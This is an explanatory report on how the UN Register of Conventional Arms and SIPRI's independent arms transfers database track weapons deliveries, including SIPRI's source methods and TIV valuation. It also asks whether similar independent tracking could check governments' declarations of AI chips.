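# Independent Arms Transfer Databases as a Check on Official Declarations, and Whether AI Chips Could Be Tracked the Same Way

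## Official arms declarations and the need for a third record

An arms declaration is a government's official statement of the weapons it has exported, imported or holds. The widest collection of declarations is the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms (the UN Register), to which states voluntarily report their arms exports and imports each year. Declarations have gaps and errors, and since the late 1960s researchers have kept their own lists of arms transfers. They compile these lists from open sources, which are published materials available to anyone, such as official reports, press coverage, company statements and commercial satellite images. The best-known list belongs to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It is a third record of a transfer, made by neither the exporter nor the importer, and outsiders can use it to check what both declare. In 2025 and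 2026, similar independent tracking developed for the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is less clear whether this tracking could be used to check a government's account of its chips.

In mid-2017, public announcements reported that Russia had delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus, and a few months later that the tanks had been used in an exercise. Battle tanks are the first category on the UN Register's form. Russia and Belarus both filed returns for 2017, but the SIPRI researcher Wezeman (2019) points out in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* that neither return included the tanks. Neither state listed them in the reports that members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe share with one another, either. Comparing the two countries' declarations would not have revealed the delivery,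 because both omitted it.

### What agreement and silence can mean

When the exporter and importer both declare the same shipment, it almost certainly took place, since otherwise both governments would have had to invent the same transfer. But matching declarations may not show which types of weapon were transferred. The UN Register requires only a total for each weapon category and partner country, so a state that buys 10 tanks of one type and 15 of another from the same seller need only report "25".

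When both sides declare a transfer and the numbers differ, the cause is often mundane. According to Wezeman, the two governments commonly interpret the weapon categories differently, count the delivery in different years, or disagree about whether a transfer has happened at all. For example, the United States does not report weapons it leases or lends, because it keeps legal ownership, but the states that receive them often do.

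When only one state reports a transfer, the records conflict only if the other state also filed a return and left the shipment out. Even then, the omission may be innocent. Exporters generally leave out kits for licensed production (making a foreign-designed weapon in the buyer's country with the designer's permission), and importers sometimes enter the finished weapons as national production. A state may also report a transfer without giving the quantity. In its return for 2017, Australia reported missiles or launchers from the United States but gave the quantity as "Not declared", while the American return listed four.

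When neither the supplier nor the recipient reports a transfer, usually none took place, but some real deliveries are missing from both records. These include the tanks in Belarus and up to 15 MiG-29M combat aircraft and up to 15 Ka-52 attack helicopters that Russia delivered to Egypt in 2017. Russian media, the manufacturer and the Russian presidential office all reported the deliveries to Egypt, but Russia omitted them from its return and Egypt filed no return. Not every such omission is concealment. The United States declared the first 18 of 36 Apache attack helicopters for South Korea in 2016 but left out the other 18 the next year, when South Korea filed no return. This was probably an oversight, since officials in both countries had spoken openly about the delivery.

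### The UN Register

The League of Nations published a yearbook of arms imports and exports from 1925 to 1938, based on official national statistics. *Arms Watch* (Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf 1993), SIPRI's study of the first year of reporting to the modern UN register, traces that register to the consensus after Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait that large build-ups of imported weapons could help to start wars. The five permanent members of the Security Council opened talks in July 1991 on restraining such sales, but the talks failed because the major suppliers could not agree, before the weapons had arrived, which sales were destabilizing. On December 9, 1991, the General Assembly made the much smaller commitment to publish figures after the transfers, by 150 votes to none, with Cuba and Iraq abstaining. States filed their first returns in 1993, for transfers in 1992.

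The original form had seven categories: battle tanks, armored combat vehicles, large-caliber artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and missile launchers. The first five closely follow the categories in the 1990 treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe. The designers wanted weapons that were suited to surprise attacks and large offensives and that governments could easily identify and count. They left out ground-to-air missiles, refueling aircraft, spare parts and upgrade kits, all of which can add to a state's military strength.

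Groups of government experts have reviewed the categories every few years and changed little. The United Nations (2016) report on the Register's operation lists the main amendments. In 2003 the experts lowered the threshold for artillery from 100 to 75 millimeters and added portable air-defense missiles. In 2006 they lowered the threshold for warships from 750 to 500 tons. The 2016 group recommended listing armed drones alongside combat aircraft and running a trial in which states would report small arms in parallel with the seven main categories. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which administers the Register, now describes its scope as "7+1", with small arms as the extra one.

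States report deliveries, but not orders or prices. The deadline is May 31. A state that traded nothing should file a "nil" return, which distinguishes it from a state that did not report. States may also provide figures for the weapons they hold and those they buy from domestic manufacturers, but the request for these is weaker. Wezeman, George and Wezeman (2024), in *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia*, call the arrangement inherently discriminatory because a country that imports its tanks must reveal every purchase to comply, while one that builds its own need not reveal any. The Southeast Asian officials they interviewed acknowledged the imbalance but said it did not affect decisions about whether to report.

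Participation has fallen far below its peak. For 2001, 124 states reported. Only 35 had reported for 2018 by the end of 2019, according to Bromley and Wezeman's *Transparency in arms transfers*, though a few late returns were likely. Participation has since recovered somewhat. UNODA received 71 national reports in 2024 and 75 in 2025 (UNODA 2026), still well under half of the UN's 193 members.

UNODA nevertheless estimates that the Register captures around 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade. The estimate is plausible because a few countries sell most of the world's major weapons and usually report. For 2017, nine of the ten largest exporters of the preceding five years filed returns, but only three of the ten largest importers did. Wezeman accepts the 90 percent figure but estimates that importers' returns cover substantially less than half of the trade, so most of what the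 Register captures is reported only by the exporter.

### Why cross-checking fails

The Register has no inspectors. Its founding resolution does not contain the word "verification", and the UN Secretariat files governments' reports without checking them. The design's only test is cross-checking, which compares the exporter's and importer's reports of the same transfer. Laurance and colleagues saw this as a mild deterrent, since a government that wants to hide a purchase must consider that the seller may disclose it.

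The deterrent works only if the other party also files a return, and often it does not. Exporters' returns for 2017 contained 306 lines, and 153 of them named an importer that had not reported. By Wezeman's count, 81 lines named importers that had reported and should therefore have had a matching entry. Only 20 did, even though he counted figures within about 25 percent of each other as a match. The problem existed from the start, with 51 of 192 transfers matching in the returns for 1992.

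If an importer files no return but its suppliers do, an outsider can reconstruct its imports from the suppliers' declarations. Laurance and colleagues did this for Saudi Arabia, a very large buyer that filed nothing for 1992. They counted 483 armored vehicles from Canada, Britain and the United States, 175 artillery pieces from France and 11 combat aircraft, as well as missiles and rockets. The result is a realistic list of Saudi imports, but it does not test the sellers' declarations, because there are no Saudi figures to compare them with. The method also depends on sellers reporting, so it could not reconstruct purchases from North Korea, which filed no return, or from South Africa, which was under a UN arms embargo and said that it could not report exports.

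A shared omission is worse because it leaves no trace in the returns. Cross-checking relies on the exporter and importer making their mistakes independently, so that one return exposes a gap in the other. But the two are partners in a contract and may have the same reasons for discretion and the same view of what counts as a transfer. Wezeman allows that some pairs may agree to leave a sale out. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, whose parties must report each year, gives researchers another official source, although *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026) put the filing rate for 2025 at 61 percent of the 115 states that owed a report. Mandatory reporting can reduce the number of missing returns, but it does little about a sale that both sides prefer to leave out, since the treaty also relies on the exporter and importer for its figures.

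### SIPRI and the logic of a third check

Sweden founded SIPRI in 1966 to commemorate 150 years of unbroken peace, and the Swedish parliament has provided most of its funding. The arms transfers project began in 1967 and is the institute's oldest continuous line of research. It published its first register in 1969, in the 1968/69 yearbook, more than two decades before the UN had one. With the update SIPRI released on March 9, 2026, the database covers 1950 through 2025.

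SIPRI has no privileged access to information. According to its *Sources and methods*, the general public can obtain all of its sources, which include newspapers, military periodicals, company reports, parliamentary records and government white papers. Where the sources are partial or disagree, as they often do, the compilers make a cautious estimate and put it in brackets. An outsider can in principle retrace the work, which would not be possible with a list that rested on secret intelligence.

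A third record is useful because it can fail for different reasons from the first two. Russia and Belarus may have had a common motive for leaving out the tanks, or a common misunderstanding of the form, but neither would stop a journalist from noticing tanks at an exercise. A well-documented delivery that appears in neither declaration is good evidence of an omission. The absence of a delivery from SIPRI's list is much weaker evidence that none took place, because the compilers can record only what somebody has published. The press can also be wrong or early. If a newspaper reports a delivery that then slips into the following year, the third record will be wrong even though the declarations are right.

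SIPRI's arms transfers database is only partly independent of official declarations, because the UN Register is among its most frequently used sources. An entry based on a government's return cannot corroborate that return, so anyone using the database as a check has to know where each entry came from. The institutions are also close in other ways. Herbert Wulf, who led SIPRI's arms transfers research, advised the UN panel that worked out the Register's procedures in 1992, and SIPRI's staff have written much of the detailed criticism of the Register. Readers can check the staff's counts against the returns, which the UN publishes, but they should know that the staff have a stake in showing that the world needs SIPRI's data.

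Wezeman and colleagues regard official figures, even incomplete ones, as a firmer basis for talks between states than anything compiled from open sources, and they do not claim that an independent list can replace declarations. One reason is that a government that wants to stall a discussion can dispute an institute's numbers indefinitely but has a harder time disputing its own. Declarations also contain facts that no outsider had found. France's report for 2017, for example, listed previously unpublished quantities for more than 600 armored vehicles for nine countries.

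### Chips as a thing to declare

An AI chip is a processor specialized for training AI models, the long computation that produces a model, or running them afterward. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Developers of large models link thousands of these chips together in a data center, a building or campus that supplies computers with electricity, cooling and network connections. Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government license before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. They have long applied to weapons, and the United States also applies them to advanced AI chips. Diversion is the movement of controlled goods from a permitted buyer to one who is not allowed to have them.

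A chip declaration modeled on the UN Register would list how many chips of each type a state had exported and imported in a year, and the countries they went to or came from. Because these figures would give little indication of how much computing power a country has, a useful declaration would also need the two items that the Register leaves optional, domestic production and holdings. Holdings would mean the number of chips of each type in the country, the data centers that house them and the companies that own or rent them. Chips differ greatly in speed, so a meaningful total would require a common unit. One candidate is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip measured by peak 8-bit operations per second. An army knows how many tanks it has, but private companies own many of the world's AI chips, so a government would have to collect the figures from them before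 it could declare anything.

A state can complete its reports under both the UN Register and the Arms Trade Treaty without giving any figures on chips. The Register's seven categories contain only weapons, and the treaty uses the same seven and adds small arms.

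## How SIPRI builds a record of an arms transfer from public sources

SIPRI's arms transfers database is a list of deals. Each record covers one type of weapon going from one supplier to one recipient. In early 2015 the database held more than 39,000 records, covering over 5,700 types of weapon (SIPRI 2015).

SIPRI lists a deal only when its researchers have reliable evidence that an order has been placed or that deliveries have begun. They record the number of weapons ordered, the weapon's designation and description, the year of the order or manufacturing license, the years of delivery and the number delivered so far. A comments field holds other information, such as the price, whether the weapons are military aid, and any "offsets", which are benefits the seller promises the buyer's economy in return for the order. If nothing has been delivered yet, the deal stays on the list with the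 delivery years blank. SIPRI's annual totals count only actual deliveries, so a large order can stay in the database for years without affecting them.

### A tank order in the public record

Poland's purchase of K2 tanks from South Korea illustrates the kind of public sources SIPRI's researchers use. On July 27, 2022, Poland's defense minister announced contracts for South Korean tanks, howitzers and light combat aircraft. The defense publisher Janes (2022) reported that Poland was buying 1,000 K2s, with the first 180 due between 2022 and 2025. But the July document was only a framework agreement. A month later, Janes reported that the Polish Armaments Agency had announced a firm $3.4 billion contract for 180 tanks. Recording the July figure as an order would have overstated the number of tanks ordered more than fivefold.

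SIPRI tracks such plans separately from deliveries. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), the fact sheet that accompanied the latest release, lists 820 South Korean tanks as on order or "preselected" for export after 2025. The table does not name the buyers, but 820 is 1,000 minus 180, so these may well be the remaining tanks in the Polish plan.

The first ten K2 tanks reached the port of Gdynia with 24 K9 howitzers on December 6, 2022, and Poland's president and defense minister received them there. The news site IR-IA's *First batch of South Korean K2 tanks and K9 howitzers arrive* (2022) gives the same delivery figures but lists the order as 189 tanks. The Armaments Agency's figure of 180 is more reliable because the agency signed the contract.

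South Korea's returns to the UN Register cover later deliveries. Defence24's *Poland Made Its Arms Imports Classified*, an article on a Polish defense news site, lists them as 10 K2s for 2022, 18 for 2023 and 56 for 2024, a total of 84. Poland left its imports of major weapons out of its 2024 return, for the first time, so there is no Polish figure to compare with the 56. Press reports are a poor substitute here. Defensemirror's *Poland Receives New Shipment of South Korean K2 Tanks, K9 Howitzers* (2024) also gives the number 84, but as the total for 2024 alone. This is probably a mistake, because the same sentence mentions another 96 tanks, and 84 and 96 add up to 180, the whole order.

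For the howitzers, press reports are more useful than the official return. South Korea declared no K9s for 2022, although 24 arrived in Gdynia that December at a ceremony attended by the Polish president. It declared 42 for 2023. It may have counted the first 24 a year late or left them out. A researcher who had read about the ceremony would enter 24 for 2022 and then have to decide whether the 42 included them.

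The table sets out the record that these sources support for the tanks. It is a reconstruction, not SIPRI's own entry.

| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number ordered | 180 | Polish Armaments Agency, through Janes |
| Designation and description | K2, main battle tank | Polish Armaments Agency, through Janes |
| Year of order | 2022 | Polish Armaments Agency, through Janes |
| Years of delivery | 2022, 2023, 2024 and later | South Korea's UN returns, then the trade press |
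| Number delivered | 84 by the end of 2024 | South Korea's UN returns, through Defence24 |
| Comments | $3.4 billion, including training, logistics and ammunition | Polish Armaments Agency, through Janes |

A later article in the trade publication Army Recognition raises the number delivered to 160, citing Polish confirmation. Nearly everything in the record therefore comes from one of the two governments, even where a journalist reported it. But Poland's public announcements are separate from its UN returns and continued after it stopped declaring its imports, so SIPRI could still estimate that South Korea supplied 47 percent of Poland's arms imports in 2021–25.

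### What counts as a transfer

SIPRI counts a delivery of weapons as an arms transfer only if it meets four conditions. The weapons must pass from one state, rebel force or international organization to another. They must be destined for armed forces, paramilitary forces (including some police) or military intelligence agencies. They must have a military purpose, which excludes an aircraft that an air force operates mainly to carry officials from other branches of government. And the supplier must transfer them voluntarily, which excludes weapons captured in battle or brought over by defectors.

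SIPRI counts gifts as well as sales, along with loans and leases of at least three months. Its list can therefore contain leased American weapons that the US declaration omits by design. It also counts weapons produced under license once they reach the recipient's forces, wherever the factory is. When several countries build a weapon together, SIPRI now names the country of final assembly as the supplier. When one state pays for weapons delivered to another, the supplier is still the state the weapons come from. In 2025 at least 25 states agreed to buy American arms for Ukraine, and SIPRI counts those arms as US exports to Ukraine.

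A government's return may follow a looser rule than SIPRI's. According to Defence24, states should report to the Register any arms that cross their borders for any reason, including those for museums and private owners. Bulgaria declared that it exported 33 self-propelled howitzers to Poland in 2024, which Defence24 connects with Polish sales to Ukraine. SIPRI's researchers would have to find out which army ended up with them. Poland and Slovakia also exchanged howitzers that year for firing tests, but SIPRI should not record that exchange because it excludes weapons supplied for evaluation.

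SIPRI's current methods page excludes weapons that a supplier sent voluntarily but without proper authorization from the supplying or receiving government. An earlier version of the page, with worked examples from 2021, included them. The change makes the database less useful as a check, because unauthorized shipments are among the things official returns are most likely to miss.

The new rule is also hard to apply consistently, because researchers who cannot identify a supplier can hardly know whether its government approved the transfer. For example, SIPRI's latest data include four artillery pieces and at least one air defense system that unknown suppliers provided to the Rapid Support Forces, one of the two sides in Sudan's civil war.

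### How the researchers handle doubt

SIPRI also lists television broadcasts, blogs, discussion forums, reference books, defense budgets and national reports on arms exports among its sources. Its researchers draw most often on newspapers, trade periodicals such as *Defense News* and *Jane's Defence Weekly*, and official publications. However, SIPRI's team has found discrepancies between different government reports from the same country, according to Aude Fleurant, a SIPRI researcher writing for the Forum on the Arms Trade.

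SIPRI puts brackets around the year of an order, the year of a delivery or the number delivered when the figure is uncertain. If the researchers know that a delivery took place but cannot identify one of the parties with acceptable certainty, they enter "unknown" for that party. Until recently they also used "multiple" for jointly produced weapons when they could not tell which partner would make the delivery.

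When sources conflict, the researchers tend to use the lower figure. SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data*, from its 2007 yearbook, calls the estimates conservative and acknowledges that they "may very well be underestimates". The error is likely to be largest for secretive buyers. George and colleagues think their total for Algeria in 2021–25 may be too low because several reports of arms deals with Russia remained unverified. They also had trouble reliably estimating American arms for Ukraine in 2025, when the United States became notably more secretive about them. A declaration above SIPRI's figure is therefore less suspicious than one below it.

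SIPRI explained in 2021 how it had decided one difficult case. Ukraine banned military exports to Russia in June 2014, yet SIPRI's new figures showed Russia as the second-largest recipient of Ukrainian arms in 2016–20. This trade consisted entirely of 15 An-148 transport aircraft. The Ukrainian company Antonov owned the design, and a Russian factory built the aircraft under a 2005 license. Russia's military had ordered them in 2013, before the ban, and several sources confirmed that it had received all 15, the last in 2018.

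The aircraft undoubtedly existed, but SIPRI had to decide whether Ukraine had still consented to their production after 2014, because production without a valid license would not be a transfer. The ban clearly stopped new exports, but it was unclear from public sources whether the ban also covered existing agreements, or a transport aircraft that Antonov had designed for civilian passengers. Ukraine was also supposed to provide components making up about 30 percent of each aircraft, so the factory would have broken the agreement if it had substituted Russian parts.

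There was little evidence of consent. A single Ukrainian media report from 2019 quoted Antonov's parent company saying that production had continued under the license. In 2016 the Russian factory's parent company had announced that it would build no more An-148s after this order, which SIPRI took as a sign that the license was still valid and that Russia did not plan to switch to its own parts. SIPRI judged the evidence against a valid license "at best weak and contradictory" and kept the aircraft in its database, dated to 2018. Its comments noted that all the Ukrainian parts might instead have arrived before the ban, or that the factory might have used substitutes. SIPRI promised to remove the aircraft if compelling evidence emerged that Ukraine had ended the agreement or that Russia had violated it.

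SIPRI says its test is whether an approved transfer is "at least reasonably probable". A stricter test would produce fewer mistakes but leave out many real transfers. Under the current test, however, a headline figure can be based on one press report. In this case, the figure appeared to show Ukraine breaking its own embargo, and a reader had to open the entry to learn otherwise.

According to the 2007 account, SIPRI keeps its sources and the calculations behind its estimates in internal files but does not publish them. The current public records have no field for sources, so a reader who wants to know whether a number came from a UN return or a newspaper has to search for the evidence again.

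### How much the figures change later

SIPRI corrects its record of a transfer when new public information appears, however old the transfer is. It also applies rule changes to every year back to 1950. In 2006, for example, it began counting some gun turrets as separate items and added them to the records for earlier years. Each annual release replaces all previous ones, and SIPRI invites users to report errors.

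Two successive SIPRI yearbooks give an idea of the size of these revisions. The appendix *The suppliers and recipients of major conventional weapons* in the 2007 yearbook contains the first figures for 2006, and the appendix of the same name in the 2008 yearbook contains the revised ones. The figures are in millions of trend-indicator values (TIV), SIPRI's measure of the volume of arms transferred.

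| Volume of transfers in 2006 | First release | Next release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total | 26,765 | 26,223 | −2% |
| US exports | 7,888 | 7,821 | −1% |
| German exports | 3,850 | 2,891 | −25% |
| Ukrainian exports | 133 | 563 | +323% |
| Chinese imports | 3,261 | 3,719 | +14% |
| Egyptian imports | 526 | 1,020 | +94% |

The world total barely changed between the two releases, because increases for some countries offset decreases for others. Figures for single countries changed much more, and Egypt's imports nearly doubled. About a quarter of Egypt's increase may come from Montenegro, which became independent in June 2006 and had no entry in the first release. The second release gives Montenegro exports of 126 for 2006, and its share of Egypt's imports over five years implies that practically all of these exports went to Egypt. Kuwait's imports for 2006 fell from 107 to zero,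 while 117 appeared for 2007, apparently because the researchers moved a delivery by a year.

The figures for older years also changed. The world total for 2005 fell by 5 percent between the same two releases, and the figure for Russia's exports that year fell by 14 percent.

Some of these revisions have causes other than new information about deliveries. SIPRI sometimes recalculates a weapon's value when it learns more about the weapon, and in 2007 it began counting guided bombs and shells. That addition can only raise a country's figure, though, so it does not explain Germany's decrease. The two releases are nearly twenty years old, and today's revisions may be larger or smaller.

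SIPRI warns users not to combine or compare figures from different editions. Anyone comparing a government's return with the database should also note the release date and check again a year later. SIPRI's first figure for the volume of Ukraine's 2006 exports was less than a quarter of the figure in the next release.

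## How SIPRI values weapons, and what its unit can show

SIPRI's list of deals can show that one country exported 50 armored vehicles and another exported six fighter aircraft, but determining which exported more requires a common unit. Governments that publish their total arms exports usually give the figure in money. SIPRI instead uses the trend-indicator value (TIV), which depends on what a weapon costs to produce and what it can do, regardless of what the buyer paid.

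### Why SIPRI does not use prices

Many deals have no reliable public price. When there is one, it almost always covers the whole deal, including spare parts, ammunition, support vehicles and training, according to SIPRI's 2007 yearbook. The $3.4 billion contract for Poland's first 180 K2 tanks, for example, covers more than the tanks themselves. Loan terms and discounts often stay secret even when the total is public. Donated weapons may have no price, so a financial total would leave them out, even though they strengthen the recipient as much as purchased weapons do.

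*Measuring International Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Bromley and Simmel 2012) reports the prices of two deals for German-designed equipment. Chile's deal for 146 used Marder infantry fighting vehicles was worth €7.3 million ($9.5 million), or about $65,000 each. An American deal for 345 Lakota helicopters, built in the United States under a German license, was worth $3 billion, including $2 billion for 20 years of support. Without the support, a Lakota cost about $2.9 million, roughly 45 times as much as a Marder. SIPRI values a Lakota at 2.2 million TIV and a Marder at 0.7 million, a difference of only about three times.

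Some deals cannot be given a price, even in principle. Holtom and Bromley, in *The International Arms Trade*, describe an agreement in which Russia canceled Vietnam's debt and promised to help modernize its shipyards. In return, Vietnam agreed to buy 20 Su-30MK combat aircraft and six submarines, and to give Russian companies a larger role in its oil industry. Nobody outside the talks could say how much of this package was payment for the aircraft.

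### How the unit works

SIPRI starts with a core set of weapons whose average unit cost it can find in open sources. Most of them are American, because the United States publishes unit production costs, according to Perlo Freeman's *How Big Is the International Arms Trade?* (World Peace Foundation, 2018). SIPRI converts these costs to constant 1990 prices to remove the effect of inflation. It then assumes that cost roughly reflects military usefulness. A $10 million combat aircraft counts as twice the resource of a $5 million one, and a $100 million submarine counts as ten times the $10 million aircraft.

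For a weapon of unknown cost, the researchers look for the core weapon that most closely fits its description. They compare the two by weight, speed, range and payload, then by features such as electronics, engine, armament and materials. The core weapon should also date from the same period. This comparison gives a value for one new weapon of that type, which SIPRI uses for every delivery, regardless of buyer or price.

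SIPRI calculates the value of a delivery by multiplying the number of weapons delivered by the value of one new weapon and a factor for condition. The factor is 1 for new weapons, 0.66 for used weapons that the supplier has significantly refurbished or modified, and 0.40 for other used weapons. The table shows this calculation for four deliveries from 2021 that SIPRI chose as examples, and for a refurbished-weapon example from 2011 that Holtom and colleagues worked out. Values are in millions of TIV.

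| Delivery | Number | Value of one when new | Factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafale combat aircraft, France to Qatar, 2021 | 6 | 55 | 1 | 330 |
| Used Centauro fire-support vehicles, Italy to Jordan, 2021 | 50 | 2.25 | 0.40 | 45 |
| D-30 aircraft engines, Russia to China, 2021 | 200 | 3 | 1 | 600 |
| F-35A combat aircraft, built in Italy under a US license, 2021 | 2 | 55 | 1 | 110 |
| Refurbished Leopard 2A4 tanks, Germany to Singapore, 2011 | 59 | 4 | 0.66 | 156 |

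The condition factors are crude. SIPRI acknowledges that the military value of used weapons can vary hugely with their state and any modifications. Classing a batch of tanks as refurbished rather than used raises the value SIPRI assigns to it by 65 percent.

SIPRI valued the Russian engines in the table at more than the other three deliveries from 2021 combined, and about as much as 11 new Rafales. Russia supplied only the engines, and China designed and built the bombers and transport planes they were for. SIPRI counts an engine separately only when it comes from a different supplier than the aircraft, ship or vehicle it goes into. If Russia had sold China complete aircraft, their value would have included the engines.

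This can noticeably change a ranking of suppliers. The world total for 2017 was 31,106 million TIV, so 600 million is nearly 2 percent of a year's trade at that level. In 2021–25, Spain ranked tenth among exporters with 2.3 percent and Türkiye eleventh with 1.8 percent. A country that sold only 200 such engines every year would therefore rank about eleventh. SIPRI counts only a few kinds of components, mainly engines, sensors, turrets and refueling systems, so makers of many other kinds get no such credit. Perlo Freeman notes that a large share of Israel's exports are components and subsystems outside SIPRI's list, and that the same limitation understates Australia's exports.

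When an exported weapon contains a major component from another country, SIPRI subtracts the component's value from the weapon's and credits it to the component's supplier. In 2025, SIPRI credited Britain with 12 million TIV for two engines for tanker aircraft France was supplying to the United Arab Emirates. Under this rule, the value of the French aircraft falls by the same amount, so the world total doesn't change.

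### Changes in the method

SIPRI values the two Italian F-35s at the full 55 million TIV each, although Italy did some of the work. Before 2006 it would have counted only part of their value, because it estimated what percentage of each license-built weapon came from the country that granted the license and counted only that percentage. With an American share of 60 percent, for instance, the two aircraft would have been worth 66 million TIV instead of 110 million. SIPRI abandoned the calculation because it had large margins of error.

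The newer rule is simpler, but it can produce odd national figures. In 2011, American factories built an estimated 55 Lakota helicopters under the German license, and SIPRI counted them as German exports worth 121 million TIV. Holtom and colleagues put Germany's exports that year at 1.2 billion TIV, of which 11 percent went to the United States. By this measure, about nine-tenths of Germany's arms exports to the United States were helicopters made in the United States.

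SIPRI defends the rule by arguing that the place of production is relatively unimportant when the aim is to track transfers of military capabilities. That is reasonable for the database's purpose, but the rule makes a TIV total less reliable as a check on a government's declaration, because exporters often leave such production out of their returns.

SIPRI has also repeatedly changed which items it values. It added radars in the 1980s, and turrets in 2006, because modern weapons increasingly depend on advanced parts from other countries. More recently it narrowed its definition of drones. The page with the 2021 examples covered unmanned aircraft with a loaded weight of at least 20 kilograms, but the current page sets the minimum at 150 kilograms and counts one-way attack drones as missiles. Because SIPRI backdates such changes, a country that exports small surveillance drones will have a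 lower recorded export volume for past years as well as new ones.

### What the trade is worth in money

SIPRI also separately estimates the trade's financial value, without using TIV. The latest estimate in its *Financial value of the global arms trade* is at least $138 billion for 2022. SIPRI added up official figures for deliveries where governments published them. For countries that reported only orders, it used their full value, and for those that reported only export licenses, it used half their value. It doubled Canada's figure, which excludes exports to the United States, because Canadian officials say these account for more than half of the country's arms exports. China publishes no financial figures, so the true global total is probably higher.

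Halving the value of licenses gives only a rough estimate of deliveries. Among European Union countries that report both, Perlo Freeman found that the long-term ratio of licenses to deliveries ranged from about 1:1 in Sweden to about 10:1 in Hungary. Working country by country, Perlo Freeman estimated the international arms trade at $88 billion to $105 billion a year for 2012–16. That estimate leaves out many military services, such as training and maintenance, which might add tens of billions of dollars. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Just how big is the international arms trade?*, published totals for 2014 ranged much more widely, from $54.1 billion to $188 billion, and both extremes came from the US government.

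SIPRI's earlier estimates include $51.1 billion for 2007 and at least $112 billion for 2020. SIPRI points out that countries do not report consistently every year, so these figures do not reliably show a steep rise in the trade.

People often mistake TIV for dollars, partly because the numbers are sometimes close. For Germany in 2011, SIPRI's 1.2 billion TIV was not far from the $1.65 billion that the German government reported for deliveries of "war weapons", or from a US congressional estimate of $1.6 billion. Holtom and colleagues call the similarity pure coincidence. The German government also licensed exports worth $6.9 billion that year, across a broader range of equipment. Worldwide, the numbers are far apart. If each TIV were a dollar, the 2017 total would be about $31 billion, roughly a third of Perlo Freeman's central estimate for the preceding five years.

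Money and volume can move in opposite directions. The value of Britain's arms export orders peaked in 2013 at £9.8 billion, but the weapons ordered that year had an unusually low total TIV. Perlo Freeman attributes the difference mainly to a large contract to service Saudi Arabia's Typhoon combat aircraft. SIPRI does not count servicing because it transfers no major weapons.

Trends in TIV cannot supply a dollar value for arms sales, but they can still help test official figures, as Perlo Freeman showed with arms that American companies sell directly to foreign governments. A US Government Accountability Office study based on customs records had put these sales at about $11.5 billion a year in 2005–09. The State Department's figures for 2012–16 averaged only $4.5 billion a year, implying a fall of about 60 percent. Perlo Freeman identified the probable direct sales in SIPRI's records of American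 deliveries and found that their volume had fallen by only 16 percent. This gave good reason to doubt the State Department's figures, which other American trade data also suggested were too low. Perlo Freeman settled on an estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

### Criticism of the values

The most serious criticism in the 2018 analysis by Perlo Freeman, who worked at SIPRI from 2007 to 2016, is about how the institute sets its values. One staff member decided them, and nobody inside or outside SIPRI had reviewed them since the early 2000s. SIPRI published no complete list of values and did not disclose its criteria for comparing other weapons with the core set. Outsiders could work out most values from a spreadsheet version of the database, but only for weapons that SIPRI had recorded as delivered at least once. The spreadsheet was on a public page that no other page on SIPRI's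 website linked to.

Some of the values are open to dispute. Perlo Freeman reports that SIPRI gave the Su-30MK, one of Russia's most advanced combat aircraft, the same value as the American F-35, a newer stealth design. SIPRI valued the F-35A and the Rafale at 55 million TIV each in the 2021 examples, and now values the F-15 Advanced Eagle, the latest version of a much older American design, at 75 million. These values may be justified, since the method also accounts for size and payload, but SIPRI does not publish the comparisons behind them.

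Even SIPRI's worked examples can be hard to reconcile with its totals. The 59 Leopard tanks for Singapore, at 156 million TIV, would be about 13 percent of Germany's exports in 2011. The same fact sheet gives Singapore's share as 7 percent, or about 84 million. Without the premium for refurbishment, the tanks would be worth 94 million, which is still more than Singapore's entire share. The fact sheet does not explain the difference.

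In its 2007 yearbook, SIPRI concedes several weaknesses in its method. It accepts the published costs of core weapons as genuine, although these may include subsidies to keep a manufacturer in business or the cost of developing technology for other programs. If these extras make a core weapon's cost too high, SIPRI will also overvalue every foreign weapon it compares with that one. The unit also doesn't account for how well the recipient can use a weapon. An F-16 has the same value in a well-trained air force as in a poorly trained one, because SIPRI measures the resource, not its effect in battle.

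*Exploring Dependence Structures in the International Arms Trade Network* (2018), a statistical study of who sells arms to whom, uses the TIV because it is consistent over time and allows comparisons between different weapons. *Separable and Semiparametric Network-based Counting Processes* (2020) objects that earlier studies of this kind treated all types of major weapons alike. It also uses SIPRI's data, but counts deliveries of combat aircraft instead of adding up TIV. This avoids any argument over values but leaves out every other weapon. Any common unit loses detail about what is being counted, including the H100-equivalent for AI chips. In TIV, 50 used Centauros are worth less than one F-35, but an army that needs armored vehicles could not use the aircraft instead.

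Despite these criticisms, Perlo Freeman considers the TIV the best available measure of the volume of the arms trade, because published production costs give it an objective basis and the financial data are so poor. How much a wrong value matters depends on how the TIV is used. If SIPRI overvalued all Russian weapons by 20 percent, the percentage change in Russia's exports from one period to the next would be unaffected, because the same error would be in both periods. But Russia's share of world exports in 2021–25 would really be about 5.7 percent instead of 6.8 percent, roughly level with Germany's instead of clearly ahead of it.

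### What the 2026 figures support

SIPRI's March 2026 fact sheet mostly uses the unit as SIPRI recommends, for shares of the total and for changes between five-year periods. In it, George and colleagues report that the volume of major arms transfers was 9.2 percent higher in 2021–25 than in 2016–20. The American share of exports rose from 36 to 42 percent, while Russia's fell from 21 to 6.8 percent as its export volume dropped by 64 percent. Differences this large would remain even if many individual weapons were valued somewhat differently. The United States exported more than the next seven suppliers combined.

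The figures also include arms given as aid, which a total based on sales could leave out. In 2021–25, almost a quarter of Germany's arms exports and 9.4 percent of American arms exports went to Ukraine as aid.

SIPRI's TIV figures do not measure spending. A March 2026 Inter Press Service article, for instance, said the United States accounted for 68 percent of the "value" of Israel's major arms imports. SIPRI's figure is a share of volume, and the American share of what Israel or the American taxpayer paid could be quite different. Poland's imports rose by 852 percent between the two periods, but that does not mean Poland spent more than nine times as much on them. For the same reason, SIPRI advises against comparing TIV with a country's GDP or military budget.

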